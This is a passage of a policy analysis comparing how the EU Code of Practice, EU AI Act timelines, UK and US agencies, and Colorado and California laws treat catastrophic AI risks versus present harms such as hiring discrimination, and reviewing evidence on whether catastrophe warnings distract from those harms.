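The remaining characteristics are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, and that a few people or events could cause disproportionate damage. None of the six concerns whether harm is already occurring, which is part of Qiao and colleagues' definition of urgency. The Code's list therefore favours risks that need safeguards before release. Every company that signs the Code has to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

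Companies have to assess these risks before release, but the EU's AI Office may not see the result until release day. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. This way, new models don't all have to wait for an official to review them. But it also means the developer's own assessment may be the last check before release, including for irreversible harm.

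The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents that a model has led to, directly or indirectly.

| Deadline for first report | Incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |

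The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines don't follow severity. A company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disruption of the power supply that may have killed nobody. This is probably because a grid failure or a network intrusion can keep spreading, and authorities who hear quickly can still limit the damage. The fact that a death can't be undone is a weak reason to allow ten days, because if a chatbot encouraged one user's suicide, other users may be having similar conversations with it.

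### What fifteen days for a rights breach implies

Breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, share the longest deadline with serious injuries, so that deadline doesn't necessarily mean the EU considers them the least important incidents. The AI Act's separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, give more weight to discrimination than the Code's table does. Their general deadline is also 15 days, but according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, it falls to two days for a "widespread infringement". Freshfields, another law firm, explains that this means a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests.

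A software company whose hiring tool unlawfully disadvantages women in several EU countries could thus have two days to report it. The developer of the underlying model could have 15 days to report its part in the same discrimination, because the Code has no two-day deadline for widespread breaches. The longer deadline is hard to justify, since the developer's model may underlie many such tools. Adding a two-day deadline to the Code would make sense.

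In some industries, AI incident reports exist mainly to protect fundamental rights. Banks already have to report major computer failures under other EU rules. A&O Shearman notes that, for AI in financial services, the AI Act requires an additional report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discrimination in approving loans.

The reporting deadline matters less than how long it takes to discover discrimination. Suppose a tool starts disadvantaging women on January 1 and an audit reveals this on October 1. With a 15-day deadline, the authorities learn of it at most 288 days after it began. A two-day deadline would reduce that to 275 days, less than 5% sooner. An audit every three months would have revealed the problem by early April.

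The European Commission says reporting on high-risk systems is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. National authorities have seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, according to Freshfields, and if the report concerns fundamental rights, they must also inform the bodies that enforce those rights. Early detection of discrimination will depend much more on audits than on how quickly companies file reports.

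### The argument for acting before harm

Incident reports come too late for irreversible harms. The best-known response is the precautionary principle. Under the version adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold note in *The Precautionary Principle* that closely related versions appear in national, EU and international law.

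*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly by applying the principle to the possibility that AI threatens humanity's existence. One of its examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A legislative analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A rule that comes after the first such model may be too late, though critics may find it absurd to regulate models that are not yet known to exist.

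A simple calculation shows why irreversibility matters so much. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another year testing it, which would cost $100 million in lost benefits. There is a 1% chance that the model would cause $20 billion of harm. If it is dangerous, the tests have an 80% chance of revealing that in time. Waiting is worthwhile if:

chance of danger × chance that tests reveal it × harm avoided by waiting > benefits lost by waiting

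If nobody can stop the harm once it begins, the left side is 0.01 × 0.8 × $20 billion, or $160 million, and the developer should wait. If the developer could instead withdraw the model after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, waiting would avoid at most $2 billion of harm, and the left side would fall to $16 million. The developer should then release the model, monitor it closely and be ready to withdraw it. The probability of harm and the damage if nobody acted are the same in both cases, but only in the second can a late response still prevent most of the damage.

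In this calculation, waiting helps only if the developer improves its tests during the year. Otherwise the chance of discovering the danger is close to zero, and so is the benefit of waiting.

### What precaution costs

Holding back a technology can also do irreversible harm. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 200 deaths a year, delaying it for a year of extra testing would result in about 200 preventable deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. In cybersecurity, the AI models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders repair them, so keeping a model from everyone leaves some flaws open. Giving it to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic does with Mythos, reduces this harm but doesn't help small firms that were overlooked in the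 vetting.

Precaution also needs a threshold, since almost anything has some chance of ending badly. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer. The precautionary principle applies only above a certain probability of sentience, so nobody can apply it confidently if they can't tell whether a system meets that threshold. The developer deciding whether to spend another year on tests has the same difficulty. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of danger is above 0.625%. A team that estimated 1% would wait and a team that estimated 0.5% would release the model, but no existing test could settle which team was right.

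These objections are much stronger against expensive measures that are hard to undo than against cheap or temporary ones. For example, a filter that a company can relax next month is easier to defend than a ban that a parliament would take years to repeal. The version of the principle in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* requires only relatively low-cost measures. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 likewise asked officials to weigh costs and benefits, keep precautionary measures proportionate and review them as the science improved.

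Deciding in advance what would justify stricter measures can help keep costs down. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends "if-then" triggers for situations of high uncertainty, so that certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. It also recommends classifying each use partly by whether errors can be reversed. For example, a benefits agency could let AI draft letters with light checks but require an official to approve any decision to stop someone's payments, because a family that misses its rent may lose its home before an appeal succeeds.

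With triggers, nobody has to follow the strictest measures until there is a sign that they are needed, and officials don't have to invent a response in the middle of a crisis. But the sign has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. A rise in reported cases is a good trigger for action on voice-clone fraud. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the trigger has to be a test result, because the first reported case could be a catastrophe.

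## Which risks get binding duties, and when

A trigger or a pre-release test protects people only if somebody has to act on it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have to check whether an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a company that sells CV-screening software in the EU has until December 2027 to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legislators intended the rules for models to apply one year before those for high-risk systems, but the gap is now more than two years. In the meantime, developers of the underlying models don't automatically have to assess discrimination either, because of a dispute over one appendix of the Code.

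### Four versions of one list

The AI Act leaves the list of systemic risks to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The main list of risks got shorter with each draft.

| Version | Published | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
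|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | Six | On the main list |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | Five | On the main list |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Four | Among other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final Code | July 10, 2025 | Four | Among the examples companies draw on when looking for further risks |

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, 2024). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it listed six types of risk, which were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, complained that the draft put bias last and defined it narrowly despite plenty of research on biased models, and that it left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive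 content.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) required companies to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. The chairs had in mind models that help make important decisions about large numbers of people, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. They excluded deliberate misuse. The list of systemic risks fell to five because automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight".

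This draft put large-scale illegal discrimination on its compulsory list of risks, although some accounts describe discrimination as optional. The confusion probably comes from a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, images of sexual abuse and harm from biased or faulty models. Companies had to consider those risks but could decide that they weren't systemic.

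The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) cut the compulsory list to four risks and downgraded "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other possible risks. A company had to select a risk from that appendix only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

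A company had to define measurable tiers for each compulsory risk, including at least one tier that it considered unacceptable. Tiers were optional for discrimination, even if the company chose to assess it. Outside assessors had to examine the risks that the company had identified, but CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that they did not have to look for risks the company had overlooked.

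### Why the chairs removed it

The chairs explained the change in a few lines of notes. Their argument seems to have been:

1. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. Discrimination isn't specific to them, because weaker models discriminate too.
3. Other laws deal with discrimination better.
4. Discrimination therefore doesn't belong on the compulsory list.

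The notes leave the point about weaker models implicit. They do stress that the chairs considered the removed risks serious.

Critics first disputed the reading of the Act, whose definition also refers to a model's reach and to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights. CDT noted that the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks in question, and argued that a model's scale of use should count as well as its new abilities. Groups including the 5Rights Foundation and Avaaz made a similar case in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). People who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council, also rejected the narrow reading in a letter to the Commission on March 25, 2025.

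The chairs' reading fits the wording of the definition better. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is in the binding text, and a preamble can help explain an EU law but can't override it. Negotiators also can't change a law by writing a letter after it has passed. But under the narrow reading, it is hard to explain why the preamble mentions discrimination at all. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

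The chairs also seem to have changed their minds about what the definition required. The Act's wording was the same in December 2024, when the second draft still listed discrimination and named "specific to high-impact capabilities" as one of the considerations behind its list. The chairs had also considered whether international bodies recognised a risk and whether a model's developer could assess it, and discrimination does well on both. The third draft dropped these practical considerations because they might change or depend on the company.

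The drafters also applied the narrow reading more strictly to some risks than to others. "Harmful manipulation" stayed on the compulsory list, and in the third draft it included large-scale fraud, even though criminals can defraud thousands of people with cloned voices and fairly ordinary models. A defender of the draft could answer that the most advanced models make manipulation much more effective, but that raises the question of whether they also make discrimination worse.

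CDT argued that they can, citing research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically remove bias, but weaker evidence that bias is specific to advanced models, since smaller models were prejudiced too. The CV experiment by Gao and colleagues doesn't support a simple trend in either direction, because the gap between White and Black names disappeared or reversed in newer models.

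A more promising argument would start from what only advanced models can do. Suppose an AI agent can run a company's entire recruitment, from writing the advertisement to negotiating the salary, and 5,000 employers start using it. An older model could have been just as biased, but nobody could have given it all those decisions, so the scale of the discrimination would depend on the advanced capability.

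### Whether other laws fill the gap

The chairs named several laws that they thought would handle the removed risks better. CDT found gaps in all of them.

| Law | Gap according to CDT |
|---|---|
| AI Act's rules on AI systems | Many products built on a model aren't high-risk, and providers of those that are may be unable to fix a flaw in the model |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
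| Digital Services Act | Duties to assess risks to rights cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to rights |

CDT is right that the last two laws are little help here. Neither covers a developer that sells access to a model but runs no large platform, and neither has much to do with recruitment.

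The criticism of the AI Act is a little too strong. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require a software company to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, and choosing a different model is a design decision. The company can also test its tool with paired CVs even if it can't see inside the model. However, it can't switch to a fairer model if all the suitable ones share the bias. CDT also noted that the draft didn't require developers to tell such companies by default how they had checked their training data for bias.

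Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every type of car that uses it. The analogy works well for defects that appear wherever a model is used, but less well for bias that changes with the task. DeepSeek models, for example, favoured women for interviews but men for salaries. Both the models and the products built on them need testing, and the third draft left testing for discrimination mostly to the companies that build the products.

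According to CDT and its co-signatories, supporters of the draft also favored the short list because they wanted compliance to be easy for companies that already had safety frameworks. The signatories replied that only one of the industry frameworks cited in the draft's explanatory material seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content. Basing the Code on existing frameworks would save companies work, but it would also repeat those frameworks' omissions.

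The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four drafting groups, also objected that the new draft made the assessment of rights risks optional. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a different complaint in *EU AI Act*. It was concerned that the draft defined risks outside an established scientific consensus, and criticised the draft for discouraging developers from sharing their evaluations. There is far more direct evidence of discrimination by existing models than of loss of control. The chairs could answer with the precautionary principle, which the draft invokes for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. That principle is a good reason to include loss of control, but it doesn't explain why the draft had to drop discrimination.

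### What the final Code requires

In the text Zacherl reproduces, the final Code has the same four compulsory risks, now called "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

To find other systemic risks, a company first compiles a list of candidates. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each candidate and decides which ones are systemic. The possible sources include "discriminatory bias" and, added in the final version, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious" infringements of fundamental rights.

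The critics therefore won firmer wording. Under the third draft, developers were to consider such risks "as appropriate", whereas the final text says that they "will draw upon" the examples. But a candidate risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic, so a developer could put hiring discrimination on its list and then remove it. The developer has to describe this process in its report to the AI Office, so officials can at least ask for better reasons.

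If discrimination does survive and risk tiers don't suit it, the company can judge it by other acceptance criteria, which it can't do for the four specified risks. This flexibility is sensible for bias, but it also makes vague criteria easier to write.

Somewhat oddly, a developer has to report a serious breach of discrimination law that its model contributed to, even if it decided before release that it didn't need to assess that risk.

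### The EU's two clocks

The argument that other parts of the AI Act would deal with discrimination also depended on when those parts would apply. In March 2025, companies expected the duties for recruitment tools to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, has since postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, such as most emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Unchanged |
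| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems with listed uses, including recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The gap between the duties for models and those for recruitment tools has grown from 12 months to 28. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. The EU's earliest rules ban practices that were already harming people, so it didn't leave all present-day harms until last. But most hiring tools aren't banned, and the EU postponed the duties meant for them.

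The official reason for the delay is that technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires, for example, "appropriate" accuracy and suitable checks for bias, and standards are supposed to turn these words into procedures engineers can follow. A company that follows the official standards can also presume it meets the corresponding requirements. Without the standards, a small software firm might pay for an expensive compliance programme and then find that it had guessed wrong.

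Digital-rights groups called the Omnibus a rollback of fundamental rights. They have a point about who the delay harms, because job applicants must wait longer for protection when institutions and industry experts are late with the standards. The delay also puts companies that prepared for 2026 at a disadvantage to competitors that did nothing.

Model providers didn't have finished standards in August 2025 either. They had the Code, which the chairs completed about eight months after the first draft. The third draft described it as a possible bridge until a standard was ready. The EU could have tried to write a similar code for recruitment tools. This would have been harder, because the high-risk rules cover many companies in fields from hiring to border control, whereas the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. But recruitment is only one of those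 fields, and a short code on testing CV software for bias seems feasible.

The delay may also last longer than 16 months for some applicants. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor could release a tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. The vendor would still have to obey discrimination and data-protection law, but a rejected applicant would have to prove a violation without the documentation that the AI Act would have required.

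### Changes of remit in the UK and the US

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept the new name and the security focus.

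The change was more a move from fairness to crime and national security than from present to future risks, since fraud and child sexual abuse are present-day harms. A division of labour can be reasonable, because Britain already has an equality regulator and a data-protection regulator, but few public bodies have the institute's technical staff and access to unreleased models. If a new model ranks disabled job applicants lower, the equality regulator will probably hear about it only after employers have started using the model. The institute can't impose binding duties on developers, so its remit determines only what the government looks for.

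In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration also called for testing advanced models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The instruction doesn't explicitly mention bias. The 2023 framework lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the features of trustworthy AI, and a separate passage recommends a diverse workforce for managing AI risks. NIST could delete the workforce passage and keep the one on fairness. Since the framework is voluntary, removing either would withdraw advice, not a legal duty.

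Another order probably matters more to job applicants. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without good reason. Biased software usually discriminates this way, because nobody needs to intend the result. The order didn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, so private plaintiffs like those in the Workday case can still sue, but they have to find the problem and pay their lawyers without much federal help.

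### Colorado and California

State legislatures have also had more trouble regulating discrimination than catastrophic risk. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting them correct errors and ask for human review.

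California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act passed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

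Rules are easier to pass when they apply to few companies and require little that is new. California's law covers a handful of rich companies and mostly makes them publish and keep promises that many had already made. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Colorado's original law would have affected thousands of employers, banks and landlords, all of whom had reasons to lobby against it. The contrast between the two therefore doesn't show that legislators simply care more about catastrophes.

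California has also acted on discrimination. Since October 2025, state regulations have specified how its employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools and required employers to keep related records for four years. Because regulators could do this under an existing civil-rights law, discrimination looks neglected to anyone who counts only AI laws.

The federal government has tried to discourage such state rules. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's discrimination law by name. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but the threat of a lawsuit gives legislators another reason to choose a weaker version.

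### What US federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture than a few prominent laws, which could mislead. It covers 684 federal documents on AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how thoroughly each document covered the 24 risks from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. A score of 1 meant no mention of a risk, 2 meant a brief mention, and 3 meant specific measures described in some detail, usually in at least a paragraph.

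The table shows the results for nine of the risks, with the share of all 684 documents added.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
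| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 (3%) | 1 |

The government documents address both catastrophic risks and present-day harms. Fraud gets more mentions than weapons and cyberattacks, and discrimination gets somewhat fewer. For both discrimination and weapons and cyberattacks, about 43% of the documents that mention the risk discuss it in detail. AI systems with goals of their own, the risk closest to loss of control, get less than half as many mentions as discrimination.

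Hung and colleagues suggest that policymakers tend to write more about risks that fit an established type of regulation, such as privacy and computer security. This explains the pattern better than time horizon does. Officials already know how to write a security requirement, but it is much less obvious which agency should prevent AI from concentrating power, or what that agency would order a company to do. Only one of the 684 documents covers power centralisation in detail, although it was among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study.

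The counts give a bill that never passed the same weight as a law in force, so they measure attention rather than binding duties. They also leave out most general laws. The Civil Rights Act applies to a biased hiring tool but does not mention AI, whereas rules for a model that might escape human control would almost have to mention it. The comparison therefore probably understates how much law there is against discrimination. Researchers had compared several models with human experts on only six documents before using Claude on the whole collection, which is a small test for a scale that depends so much on judgement.

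Hung and colleagues also compared the attention that each economic sector received with how vulnerable experts thought it was. For each risk, the simpler of their two measures is:

divergence = vulnerability on a scale from 0 to 1 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a score of about 1. Only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. The researchers combined the gaps for all 24 risks, giving large gaps extra weight, and finance had the largest overall gap. When they also accounted for depth of coverage, finance and healthcare had the largest gaps.

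This is a useful way to find places that deserve a closer look, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of the necessary rules are missing. A law against all AI-enabled fraud would protect bank customers without mentioning banks, yet it would make the gap look larger. Finance and healthcare also have extensive rules that the collection leaves out because they aren't specifically about AI. Hung and colleagues accept these points and recommend using the scores only to rank sectors.

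They also warn that legislation can be too slow when a risk is urgent. Some laws in the collection passed more than a year after being proposed. The slowest took 664 days, but it dealt with research fellowships at the National Weather Service, so it is weak evidence of how fast Congress could act in an emergency. Still, the EU's 16-month wait for a hiring law, which came after the law had passed, is about as long as many of the delays that worry them.

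## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about AI catastrophe take time, money and public concern away from people harmed by AI today, who need them more. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It called such fearmongering "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to the editorial.

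### The argument and its mirror image

The critics' argument is about crowding out, which happens when attention or resources given to one risk reduce those given to another:

1. Attention and political effort are limited.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take a share of them.
3. That share comes from present-day harms.
4. The warnings therefore harm people now.

Attention is limited, but the amount that goes to AI can grow. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds twenty hearings a year, including four on AI, all about present-day harms. After a wave of warnings, it decides to hold three hearings on catastrophic risk. It can keep all four hearings on present-day harms if it drops three on broadband, but only one if it keeps the total for AI at four.

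The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that the lost attention would have protected somebody. A hearing on hiring tools does little for a rejected applicant if it leads to no new rule or enforcement.

The opposite concern is that a focus on present harms leaves catastrophic risks unaddressed. A reader commenting on the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who think bias is the real problem with AI will look for a fix for bias, and may draw money and talent away from research on keeping advanced AI under control. They may then support building more powerful systems as long as those systems aren't biased. The commenter argues that halting the development of advanced AI would help with both problems. But a halt would do nothing about the hiring tools that employers already use.

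### Motives and effects

Some critics also say that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people. In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026), who once ran the British government's Strategy Unit, blames "deliberate strategies of distraction". He argues that AI companies have to tell investors their technology will transform the world, which makes people ask why private companies should control it. Vague statements about existential risk then fill the media, he says, "diverting journalists and politicians from thinking about present-day governance".

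Mulgan's evidence of lobbying is fairly good. He reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. But companies could lobby against regulation without mentioning extinction, and their leaders could lobby while sincerely fearing it. Mulgan also counts university ethics centres among the distractions, because they attract bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. His complaint is therefore mainly about talk that replaces binding rules, whatever risk it concerns.

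In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls such stories "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom worked at universities and had no ties to a company. More than half put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or permanently strip it of power, at 10% or higher. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when Anthropic did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

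Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most of the signatories, including themselves, were academics who didn't work for industry. They called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy" because the two share causes, such as competitive pressure to release systems without enough checks.

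This is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the worry, but weaker evidence against the claim that some of them exploit it. An executive could fear extinction and still be glad that a hearing on it left no time for copyright. Showing that this happens would require evidence such as internal lobbying plans, which Mulgan doesn't provide.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did, and that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation because it could easily lead to more. They also doubt that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risks.

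The motives behind a warning about catastrophe don't determine whether it takes time away from other problems. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch makes an argument that depends much less on motives. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to a particular way of comparing those risks with present-day harms, which they say "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today".

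Loi and colleagues criticise longtermism, which they describe as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future and a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit is a million lives, which no programme against hiring bias could match. They conclude that under such a calculation "one framework is designed to override the other". They also think it undervalues slower dangers. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe.

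This objection is convincing against anyone who sets priorities by counting future generations, but many people worry about catastrophes without doing so. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure as few as 51 people.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, as admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He distinguished the effect of warnings about catastrophe on individual opinions from their effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and he thinks the evidence hasn't confirmed fears about either.

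### What warnings do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the effect on opinions. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person took part in only one.

One group read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks from AI, a second group read about immediate risks, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

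Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. Not every study included all three questions. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
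| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would have looked significant by chance.

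The warnings made people somewhat more worried about what AI could do to humanity, and most of the changes for immediate risks were also increases. Regardless of what they had read, people in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

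The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. The crowding-out argument would predict such a fall, since people who have just read about extinction might find biased software less important. The third study didn't replicate it, but its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Half the people in the second study were also British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate risks, while those in the third rated all of them. A small effect is therefore still possible.

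*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the findings "rather definitive", which goes too far. Hoes said more carefully, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. Participants also read only five headlines, once, which is quite different from following the news for years.

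Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a minister has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against a simple theory in which individuals become distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

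The reverse claim, that attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe, needs its own test. Hoes and Gilardi had a group read only about immediate risks, but they drew no conclusion about whether this made people less worried about catastrophe.

### Which messages move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and had to pick the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find messages that would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

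Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The results don't simply favour present-day harms over future ones. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, also did poorly, as did mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower its score a lot. The mental health score was low largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with political action.

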